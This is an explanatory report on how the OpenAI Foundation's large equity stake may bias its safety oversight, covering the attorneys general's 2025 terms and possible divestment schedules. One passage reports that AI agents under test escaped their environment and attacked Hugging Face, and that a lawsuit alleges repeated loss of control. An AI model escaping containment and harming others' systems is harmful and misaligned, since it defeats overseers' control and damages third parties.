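# Proposals to insulate AI-lab foundations from their equity stakes

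## What is the conflict between a foundation's wealth and its oversight?

The OpenAI Foundation is a US charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and owns roughly a quarter of it. The charity's board can replace the company's directors, and one of the board's committees can stop the company from releasing an AI model. Nearly all of the charity's wealth is in OpenAI shares. If the committee holds back a model for safety reasons and investors value the company less as a result, the charity loses some of that wealth.

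Proposals to insulate such a foundation from its shares aim to break this link while leaving the charity in control. Some come from OpenAI's critics. Others are drawn from what older charities did when much of their wealth was in one company's stock, and no one has proposed them for OpenAI. The main options are to sell the shares on a fixed timetable, have an independent committee manage them, separate voting power from economic interest, have conflicted directors withdraw from particular decisions, and have state attorneys general, who supervise charities in the United States, set conditions.

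### What a foundation is, and whom its directors serve

A charity has no owners to choose its directors or share its profits, as shareholders do in a business. Nobody may take its surplus for personal gain, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose written in its founding documents. The word "foundation" usually means a charity that holds a large pool of wealth, called an endowment, and makes grants from it. Its directors have two main legal duties, a duty of care to inform themselves and deliberate properly, and a duty of loyalty to put the charity's interests ahead of their own.

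The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI on the terms of its restructuring, states that the Foundation's directors owe those duties to the Foundation, to its mission and to the public who are meant to benefit. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. The beneficiaries therefore include people who will never use an OpenAI product or receive a grant.

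Most large American grant-makers are private foundations under tax law and must pay out 5 percent of their assets each year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explained that the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, is legally a public charity, so the payout rule does not apply to it. Five percent of its shareholding at the end of 2025 would have been about $7 billion. Without the payout requirement, the foundation can keep shares that it would otherwise most likely have to sell to raise that money.

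### How the pieces fit together

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring, the recapitalization, that turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC ("the company" from here on) and the nonprofit into the OpenAI Foundation. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

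The Foundation's power over the company comes from special shares called Class N, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, a right to remove them, and a veto over some large steps, such as a sale of the company or a change to its stated mission. Under the California memorandum, only the Foundation's own board can decide to give these shares up. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the original plan, pointed out that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

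The Foundation's money is in ordinary equity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this is the same type of stock that every other investor holds, and it rises and falls with the company's value. At the recapitalization, the Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent.

The Foundation's voting rights and financial stake are in different shares, so it could in principle give up one and keep the other. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) warn investors that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still choose the board. Both are members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups that has campaigned over the restructuring. The possibility of selling the stake without losing control of the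 board is encouraging for anyone who wants to insulate the Foundation.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later. It pays out if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price above that mark. Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for not disclosing how many shares the warrant covers.

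The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board rather than the company's, oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer, while most of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards.

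The same board is responsible for the Safety and Security Committee's decisions and for the endowment. Halting a release delays revenue or sends it to a rival. Investors then value the company less, the Foundation's shares fall along with everyone else's, and the Foundation has less to give away.

### How large the stake is

The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. By 31 December 2025 the stake was worth $140.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation also held $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant, bringing the total to about $167 billion. That year it granted about $41 million, or about 0.03 percent of the value of its equity, to more than 200 organisations.

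The Foundation's tax filing made these figures public in December 2026. TMTPost's Chinese-language article on the filing, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, noted that the total exceeds the assets of Harvard University and of the Gates Foundation. It also reported that the Foundation had increased its grant-making, approving $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paying out several hundred million dollars of it.

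The stake has grown in value since the filing's cut-off date, although the percentage has probably shrunk. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) valued the company at $730 billion in February, before new investment. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Raises $110B, Locks in 5 GW of NVIDIA AI Capacity* estimated the Foundation's holding at more than $180 billion at that price. The funding round closed on 31 March with $122 billion committed, and OpenAI (2026) valued the company at $852 billion, including that money.

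When a company issues new shares, existing holders who buy none end up with a smaller fraction of it. If the Foundation bought none in this round, its 26 percent stake, worth about $190 billion at the $730 billion valuation before the round, fell to about 22.3 percent of the $852 billion valuation afterward. The figure could be slightly higher, because Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's contribution depended on OpenAI's going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that money, the Foundation's stake is about 23 percent.

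Some sources give higher figures. Bracy and Aguilar still put the Foundation's stake at 26 percent in July 2026, and MEXC's *OpenAI's Cap Table Is Out* (2026) described a leaked shareholder table that puts it at 25.8 percent. That table seems to be compiled from public filings and secondary-market data, and its figure is hard to reconcile with a funding round that sold up to a seventh of the company.

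In November 2026 the company raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At 22 or 23 percent, the Foundation's equity would now be worth an estimated $275 billion to $290 billion, more than double its value at the recapitalization. Shares issued to staff in the meantime would lower this estimate.

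| Date | Value of the company | Foundation's equity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $500 billion (implied) | 26%, about $130 billion |
| End of 2025 | about $540 billion (implied, at 26%) | $140.2 billion, plus $26.8 billion in share rights |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | about 22–23%, about $190 billion (estimate) |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about 22–23%, $275–290 billion (estimate) |

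### A delay that costs 10 percent

Suppose the SSC finds a dangerous capability in a new model and delays its release for some months. A competitor takes customers in the meantime, and investors cut their valuation of the company by 10 percent. Based on figures for the end of 2025, the Foundation's equity would lose $14 billion in value, about 340 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025.

The ratio is so large partly because the grants were so small. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, the loss equals 14 years of spending instead of 340, which is still a great deal for one decision. On the November 2026 valuation, a 10 percent fall would cost roughly $28 billion, more than the $25 billion the Foundation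 has pledged to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI.

The 10 percent figure is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. A real delay might cost far less, or the price might recover within weeks. The loss would also be on paper, since the Foundation would still have the same number of shares and would not lose any grants it had already paid. A delay that averted a disaster could even leave the shares worth more than a release would have. But the directors have to decide beforehand, when they can easily estimate the immediate cost of waiting but can only guess at the harm it would avoid, which may never happen.

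A private company gets a new valuation every few months, when it raises money. After the company's planned stock-market listing in 2027, the Foundation's directors will be able to see how the share price responds to a safety decision on the day they announce it.

### Why the conflict survives when no director owns a share

Most rules about conflicts of interest concern individuals' personal interests. A director who owns shares in a supplier, or whose spouse works there, has a personal reason to favour that supplier. The usual remedies are to disclose the interest, sell it or stay out of the decision. The California memorandum takes this approach to the company's board by requiring a majority of directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment.

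By that measure, OpenAI looks better than many technology companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive and a director of the Foundation, was reportedly taking no equity in the restructured company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Not For Private Gain was more critical, because some of the directors OpenAI counts as independent have dealings with it through other businesses.

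If the Foundation replaced its whole board with unpaid directors who own no OpenAI stock and do no business with the company, they would still oversee the same endowment, and a 10 percent fall in its value would still cost the Foundation $14 billion. This is an institutional conflict of interest because it comes from the organisation's own finances, regardless of who sits on the board.

An institutional conflict of interest influences directors through their loyalty to the charity, whereas a personal one tempts them to be disloyal. Conscientious directors worry about the endowment because looking after it is part of their job. They have told researchers and patients to expect $25 billion, and they have hired staff to spend it. A director who worries about how halting a release would affect the endowment and these plans is not acting corruptly, and may not notice that the worry has changed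 how they judge the evidence of danger. Disclosing the conflict does little, since everyone already knows about the shares. The director also can't hand the decision to an unconflicted colleague, because every director of the Foundation is responsible for the same balance sheet.

This may not count as bias at all. Fourteen billion dollars would pay for a lot of medical research, so a director who considers that sum is arguably thinking about the mission. The charter of OpenAI Group PBC requires the company's directors to consider only the mission in safety and security matters and to ignore stockholders' financial interests. But the Foundation is itself a stockholder, and its money exists to serve the mission, so the rule does not fully settle whether directors may consider the endowment. Giving it some weight is defensible. The worry is that directors will give it too much, because its value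 appears in the accounts every year and the safety concerns weighed against it have no dollar value.

### OpenAI's case that the interests align

OpenAI presents the link between the Foundation's wealth and the company's success as a strength of the design. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) argued that the business advances the mission through its products and the Foundation through its grants. As the company does better, the Foundation's shares are worth more, and the Foundation has more to spend on philanthropy. In its account of its structure, OpenAI likewise describes the shared equity as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth".

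A second part of the argument is that growth serves the mission even before the foundation makes any grants. When OpenAI announced its $122 billion funding round, it wrote that the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI is to put useful systems in people's hands early. On this view, delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that AI would have helped to find. A foundation with no financial stake in the company's success might be too ready to say no.

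Without its shares, the Foundation would have little money to pursue its large mission. Safety and profit also go together in many decisions, because customers leave a product that leaks their data or gives dangerous advice. A holder with a 15-year warrant has reasons to avoid a scandal that would wreck the company in year three.

But those decisions don't require a safety committee, because the company's managers will choose caution on their own when it is profitable. The SSC's veto is useful only when caution would cost the company money but benefit the public, and in those cases the Foundation's shares give it a financial reason not to use the veto.

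A foundation's financial interest can conflict with its mission, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that releasing a model carries an expected harm of $100 billion, of which the company would bear $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers would bear the rest. Holding the model back would cost the company $54 billion, a tenth of its implied value at the end of 2025. Waiting would reduce total losses from $100 billion to $54 billion, but it would raise the shareholders' losses from $10 billion to $54 billion. The Foundation's endowment, with its 26 percent stake, would lose $2.6 billion from a release and $14 billion from a delay, so like every other shareholder it would do better financially from a release, even though the Foundation's mission favors waiting.

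The conflict grows with the size of the danger. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so an accident ten times worse than one that bankrupts the company would cost them nothing extra. A share price is therefore a poor guide to the disasters that a mission about all of humanity should weigh most heavily.

Not For Private Gain took the charter's mission-only rule as a sign that the attorneys general recognized that shareholders and the public have conflicting interests in safety decisions. That reading seems reasonable, since there would be little point in telling directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests if those interests never conflicted with safety. The group also feared that the warrant, which pays only if growth is very fast, would lead the SSC to favor speed.

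It also warned that the AI resilience programme might avoid funding technical research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's own models, because the findings would cost the company money. Taylor's 2026 plan for the programme includes support for independent testing of AI models. A fair test of the concern will be whether the money reaches researchers who look for faults in OpenAI's products.

The argument so far is based on incentives. Not For Private Gain did not identify any SSC decision that the Foundation's shareholding had influenced. Outsiders would struggle to identify one, because a committee that approved a risky model for the sake of the endowment would look much like one that honestly judged the model safe. The group therefore asked the attorneys general to require written records of the SSC's reasoning, made at the time of each important decision.

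### Whether any other foundation is in this position

OpenAI appears to be the only leading AI developer controlled by a charity that also owns a large part of it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* described OpenAI's structure as unusual because a nonprofit remains formally in charge. Bracy and Aguilar wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit will be the first American charity of its type to take a company it controls public.

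The closest well-known comparison is the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls a maker of best-selling diabetes and weight-loss drugs and spends its share of the profits on research and health. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported the comparison and critics' reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants. An independent board addresses personal conflicts of interest but not the institutional one, because the Danish foundation's wealth also falls when its company's does.

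OpenAI's foundation is the only case to study, so nobody can compare AI-lab foundations that kept their shares with ones that sold them. Evidence on remedies has to come from OpenAI's own documents, from charities that held large stakes in hospitals, insurers or manufacturers, and from reasoning about incentives.

### Five tests for a remedy

Each remedy faces the same five questions.

1. How much of the bias does it remove? The 10 percent example gives a rough measure. Had the Foundation sold half its equity and put the proceeds into unrelated investments, the same delay would have cost it about $7 billion instead of $14 billion.
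2. Does the Foundation keep control? A charity with no stake and no veto would have perfectly clean motives and no way to act on them.
3. What does it cost the charity? If the Foundation had sold everything at the recapitalization for $130 billion, it would have missed a gain of more than $140 billion in about a year. It would also have been safe from a crash.
4. Is it feasible? There may be too few buyers for a holding this size, or too few qualified people with no ties to the company. The other shareholders may refuse to go along.
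5. Can anyone enforce it? A policy that the Foundation's board adopts for itself is one that the same board can drop, most easily in the week when it becomes expensive. A remedy that is meant to hold in that week needs somebody outside the Foundation with the legal power to insist on it.

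## What did the attorneys general require of OpenAI in 2025?

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware but holds assets in California, where the attorney general also supervises charities. OpenAI therefore wanted both offices to allow its restructuring, and both did, with conditions. The office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, agreed to the memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. A day later, Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, issued a statement of no objection to the transaction.

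The two documents contain nearly the same terms, about 20 in each. The terms determine who appoints the company's directors, what those directors may consider and who can stop a release. Neither document restricts what the Foundation does with its ordinary shares.

### How the states changed OpenAI's plan

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the whole business and that the nonprofit hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain concluded that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The company's directors would at best have balanced the mission against investors' interests.

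Jennings had opened a review two months earlier, when news of the conversion came out. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she and Bonta prompted OpenAI to change its plan, and in 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the new plan. The table, drawn from Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows the first plan alongside what came before and after it.

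| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 proposal | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's reach | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none over the company | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
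| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% (reported in 2023), plus all profits above a cap on investors' returns | About $30 billion, or 9–19% (reported in January 2025) | 26%, about $130 billion, plus the warrant |

The December plan would have avoided a conflict between the nonprofit's wealth and its oversight by removing the oversight, including the power to halt a release. The states' bargaining kept that power in the nonprofit's hands, and the nonprofit also received a larger stake than the one reported in January. A 10 percent fall in the company's value would cost the nonprofit $13 billion on the stake it received, compared with $3 billion on the earlier one.

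Both gains were worth having, and the states were reasonable to seek them, but the two conflict. Jennings's review aimed to put the safety mission first, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it a fair deal in money and access to technology. In California, Bonta's office agreed not to object, relying on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. In these negotiations the shares were compensation owed to a charity, and for that purpose more shares were better. Neither state's published account suggests that officials also saw the shares as a risk to the charity's judgment. When Jennings's office wrote about keeping money from diluting the mission, it meant the company's financial interests and did not mention the Foundation's.

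### What the mission-only rule does

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' interests, so a director can properly vote to release a risky model partly because a delay would hurt investors. The mission-only rule, in paragraph 8 of the California memorandum and paragraph 6 of the Delaware statement, prohibits this reasoning in safety and security matters by excluding "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

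This changes the law that applies to the directors, making a vote for release unlawful if the reason for it was the share price. It should also protect directors who vote for caution. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue directors for wrongly balancing profit against other interests, and a shareholder might well sue over an expensive delay. At OpenAI, that shareholder would have to explain why directors should have considered something the charter barred them from considering. Not For Private Gain called the rule a critical foundational requirement, and in 2026 described it as the most important concession.

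The rule has gaps, though, and several of them matter for the Foundation's shares.

The wording is less clear about the Safety and Security Committee than about the company's board. The paragraph on stockholders' interests binds the board, and the matters it covers include decisions by the committee's members. But the committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair's duties come mainly from a separate paragraph, which requires the Foundation's directors to advance the mission with loyalty and care. It is therefore unclear whether the chair may count the endowment as a means to the mission or must ignore it as a stockholder's interest. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better. Neither attorney general's office asked for a sentence telling the committee to disregard the value of the Foundation's own holdings, which would have settled the matter.

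The mission covers more than safety, so a director who must consider only the mission can still weigh other goals. OpenAI argues that early release spreads the benefits of AI, and a director may lawfully vote for release on the ground that delay deprives people of those benefits. If the endowment has subtly biased that director's judgment, the director may sincerely believe this argument, and could still lawfully vote for release because of it.

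Outsiders don't know how far the rule reaches, because OpenAI has not published its understanding of "safety and security" or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which commercial interests and the mission may diverge, such as lobbying. If OpenAI lobbied against a safety law to protect its revenue, it could argue that the rule did not apply.

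The rule also does not change the Foundation's balance sheet. The directors have to ignore the Foundation's shares, much as a judge might promise to ignore shares he owned in one of the parties. That promise would not make the judge impartial, and courts do not rely on such promises. The directors' situation differs in that the shares belong to the charity they serve.

### Could written records make the rule checkable?

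A rule about what people may consider is hard to enforce. Not For Private Gain requested written records showing that the committee had considered only the mission and had done so effectively, but neither agreement requires such records.

The request is easy to grant. A record made at the time is harder to alter in the directors' favor than a recollection, and an attorney general who doubted a decision could demand to see it. Writing down reasons also makes it awkward to approve one model on evidence that had been enough to hold back another. But directors who know that a regulator may read the minutes will leave financial considerations out of them, and a director who has talked himself into thinking a model is safe will record that belief honestly. The record would reveal carelessness and crude commercial arguments much more reliably than bias.

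The record would probably be more useful if it also listed the papers that the committee had in front of it. Under the memorandum, the committee's chair receives all the information that the company's board regularly gets. He needs much of it, because he can't oversee the company without knowing its plans. But that information presumably includes revenue forecasts and the cost of a late launch, which he is supposed to disregard. If a release review excluded those figures and the exclusion was recorded, an outsider could check it.

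### The committee, the second director and the training

The terms also give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, in addition to its authority to demand safety measures. The company must give California a copy of that contract, and the Foundation must warn the state before any material change to the committee's authority. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but its other members may.

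A less noticed clause requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. This matters slightly for the endowment, because the committee could have a full-time technical staff without using grant money.

Both states also required that, within a year, a second director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training, so a company officer helps teach directors about their duties to the Foundation.

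These measures address divided roles. Directors who sit on both boards have to keep track of which one they are acting for, and Not For Private Gain doubted that even the most conscientious people could do this consistently. Directors who serve only the Foundation avoid that confusion, but the institutional conflict remains because the Foundation owns shares. Training that teaches these directors loyalty to the Foundation may make them care more about what those shares are worth.

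For supervision, the memorandum requires senior people from the company to be available to meet with California's officials every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The clause does not mention members of the Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are most exposed to the conflict. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but the memorandum does not explicitly require the report to disclose the Safety and Security Committee's decisions.

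### What the terms leave out

None of the 28 paragraphs in California's memorandum sets a timetable for selling shares, an investment policy or a rate at which the Foundation must pay out its wealth, and none creates an independent committee to manage the investments. Delaware's statement also lacks all four. Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the clauses of the two agreements in September 2026, and none of the Delaware provisions it listed dealt with any of the four. The group described the provisions it left out as standard contract terms and a right to hire experts. Jennings's own summary of her conditions doesn't cover investments either.

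The clause on advance notice shows the same priorities. The Foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

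The Foundation must notify California, but not Delaware, before agreeing to move its headquarters to another state. If California wants outside experts to review any of the listed changes, the Foundation pays for them. Neither state's list includes sales of ordinary shares, so under these terms the Foundation could sell half its OpenAI stock, or resolve never to sell any, without telling either state.

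That omission helps a board that wants to diversify, because it could start immediately without a regulator's permission and without endangering its control. The states also had some reason to be wary of ordering a sale. OpenAI was a private company with no open market for its stock, and a forced sale at the October 2025 price would have cost the charity most of the gain since then. Regulators also generally leave investment decisions to a charity's board. But these reasons don't explain why the states didn't require notice, which would have cost the Foundation nothing and let them see whether its exposure was growing or shrinking.

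Some critics had asked for much more. According to LAist, EyesOnOpenAI had argued for over a year that the attorneys general should make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. It cited the conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross of California as a precedent. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, asked both offices to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The states instead kept the existing charity in place and strengthened its control over the company.

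### The first year

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review covered 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, in several cases because nothing public suggested otherwise. It marked three as potentially broken, including the mission-only rule and the duty to give the Foundation staff and resources. The training, the meetings and the committee's contract are all out of public view, so even lawyers who follow OpenAI closely could not tell whether it had met its commitments on them.

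The best evidence that the committee works is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. In October 2025 Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is such evidence, and it counts against the idea that a foundation with a large stake will never say no.

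How much the delays count depends on facts OpenAI has not released, such as when they happened, how long they lasted and what they cost. A week's wait for more test results puts almost no pressure on the endowment. A delay of months while a rival launches would be a harder case, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has faced one.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Not For Private Gain argued that these choices call into question whether the company was putting safety first, as the mission-only rule requires. The choices may show haste, poor monitoring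 or both, but they don't show that anyone was thinking about shareholders. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had heard of the earlier escapes. OpenAI responded that the committee would oversee the investigation.

The same review found no public sign that the committee had any dedicated staff. It also pointed to testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". It would be unfair to read his answer as giving up oversight, since the question was about research. Still, a board that sees its charity mainly as a grant-maker will tend to measure success by how much money it can give away.

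OpenAI met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This standard is sensible, but the mission-only rule can't meet it by itself.

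The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026 for the agreement's first anniversary, gave OpenAI credit for meeting the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on the company's board. The critics described Christiano's appointment as a last-minute step that looked like public relations after the Hugging Face attack. The timing lends this some support, but a company looking for a harmless appointee to satisfy a clause would be unlikely to pick someone who had just warned of catastrophe.

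The report card's charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is weaker. It rests on OpenAI's tax form for 2024, filed in November 2025. The mission statement on that form omits the word "safely", which earlier filings had included (Fortune, 2026). But the memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the statement on the tax form, and Not For Private Gain, which criticized the restructuring, rated OpenAI compliant on that point.

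Neither attorney general appears to have published a finding on OpenAI's compliance, but both have opened investigations. California served a subpoena in late September, according to its Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had done the same, a year after approving the restructuring.

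In mid-November California sued the company and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes a warning about loss of control that Christiano had published when he joined the Foundation's board, without naming him.

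The mission-only rule was meant to prevent directors from putting growth ahead of safety. Yet California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for breach of the memorandum. One likely reason is that a nuisance is easier to prove, because the state can point to what the agents did to other people's computers instead of having to establish what the directors had in mind.

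## Would selling the shares on a schedule remove the conflict?

Selling a share removes the conflict that share creates. If the endowment held no OpenAI stock, it would lose no money when the Foundation halted a release, and the Foundation could still appoint the company's directors through its Class N shares. But the conflict would remain for the shares not yet sold, and selling them all could take more than five years, since the Foundation's equity was worth about $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation.

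Nobody appears to have proposed a diversification schedule for the OpenAI Foundation, meaning a binding timetable for selling a concentrated holding and reinvesting the proceeds broadly. Bracy and Aguilar mentioned a possible sale only as a risk to investors. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, wanted the nonprofit to receive cash because it needed money for grants. A schedule would therefore have to draw on charity law and on how company insiders sell large holdings.

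### Does the law already require it?

Delaware and California have both adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a model law on how charities invest. The act requires a charity to diversify its investments unless its board reasonably concludes that, because of special circumstances, keeping them serves the fund's purposes better. The board must also decide within a reasonable time after receiving property whether to keep it. The Foundation received its present stake in October 2025, so its board should have decided by now, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a decision.

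The act exempts assets, such as a museum's paintings, that a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose rather than as an investment. The Class N shares fit that exemption well because they exist to give the Foundation control. OpenAI describes the ordinary shares as an investment would be described, calling them "conventional equity" and saying they link the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value, so they fit the exemption badly. They carry some votes that help protect the directors the Foundation appoints, but that would be a weak reason to exempt the whole holding.

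The board's better argument is that special circumstances justify keeping the shares. OpenAI is a private company whose shares have no open market and have risen quickly in value. The act also lets a charity consider whether an asset has a special relationship to its mission. These are respectable reasons to keep the shares in 2026, but the lack of a market will end once the company lists. The special relationship is also a drawback, since holding the shares gives the Foundation a reason to go easy on the company it oversees.

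Directors may fear being blamed for selling too early. The act protects them, because courts must judge an investment decision by what the board knew at the time, not by how the shares performed afterward. A public charity also generally pays no capital gains tax, so the Foundation would not face the tax bill that often keeps company founders from selling.

Still, the duty to diversify does little to address this conflict. It is meant to protect charities from losing money, and a board could probably satisfy it by writing down sensible reasons for keeping the shares. The act doesn't treat a concentrated holding as a threat to the directors' judgment.

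### Has the Foundation sold anything?

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any sale of shares by the Foundation, but the Foundation has been getting cash from some source. It began 2025 with about $14 million in cash, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That was less than its grants for the year, and it has given away far more since. When Taylor announced the Foundation's $1 billion plan in March 2026, he did not say whether the money would come from selling shares, from the company or from donors.

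The published valuations don't show whether any shares have been sold, either. In early 2026 OpenAI put the stake at more than $180 billion. The full 26 percent stake would have been worth $190 billion at the $730 billion valuation, so OpenAI's statement is consistent with no sales or with sales of several billion dollars.

The agreements with the attorneys general do not restrict sales of the ordinary shares. Bracy and Aguilar wrote that the Foundation can divest "at any time", but other terms may limit when it can sell. Private companies commonly require shareholders to get their consent before selling, and investment banks that manage a listing usually ask large holders to promise not to sell for about six months afterward. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Foundation has accepted such terms. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, so it should be able to get the company's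 consent, but it would have to negotiate with the banks.

### What a schedule has to fix

The schedule needs a start date that does not depend on when the company goes public, because the company can keep postponing its listing. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed to go public but had not chosen a date, and said "it may be a while", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The foundation could begin with small private sales on a fixed date and sell faster after the listing.

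The schedule should fix the number of shares sold each quarter. If it fixed the dollar amount instead, the Foundation would sell fewer shares as the price rose, and its exposure would grow during a boom. The schedule should also omit the minimum sale price that many sellers set, because a minimum would give the Foundation's directors a new reason to keep the share price up. If a safety delay pushed the price below the minimum, sales would stop and the endowment would stay exposed for longer.

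Insider-trading law gives the Foundation another reason to sell on a schedule. A shareholder who sells while knowing important facts that buyers lack risks breaking the law, and the Foundation's directors will nearly always know such facts. Most of them sit on the company's board, and the Foundation's safety committee, the SSC, learns of dangerous capabilities before the public does. Rule 10b5-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, offers insiders a defence if they adopt a written trading plan when they have no inside information and then don't change it. The Foundation would need to adopt its plan at one of the rare times when its directors have no such information. After that, sales could continue through a safety crisis without anyone deciding to sell.

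The power to suspend sales matters more than any other term. If the Foundation's board could pause the schedule whenever it thought the price too low, it would be watching the share price again. A stricter design would suspend sales automatically when the market closes or a court orders it. Any other pause would require written consent from an outsider, who could be the attorney general of California or Delaware. An independent committee could carry out the sales.

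The proceeds should go into assets that do not depend on OpenAI. A fund that tracks the whole US stock market is a poor choice because it would put a good deal of the money into Microsoft, a large OpenAI shareholder, and into OpenAI's big suppliers. Shares in OpenAI's rivals are also a poor choice, because the foundation could profit when OpenAI delays a model. Government bonds and stock funds that leave out the AI industry would avoid both problems, but with a somewhat lower expected return.

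### How long would it take?

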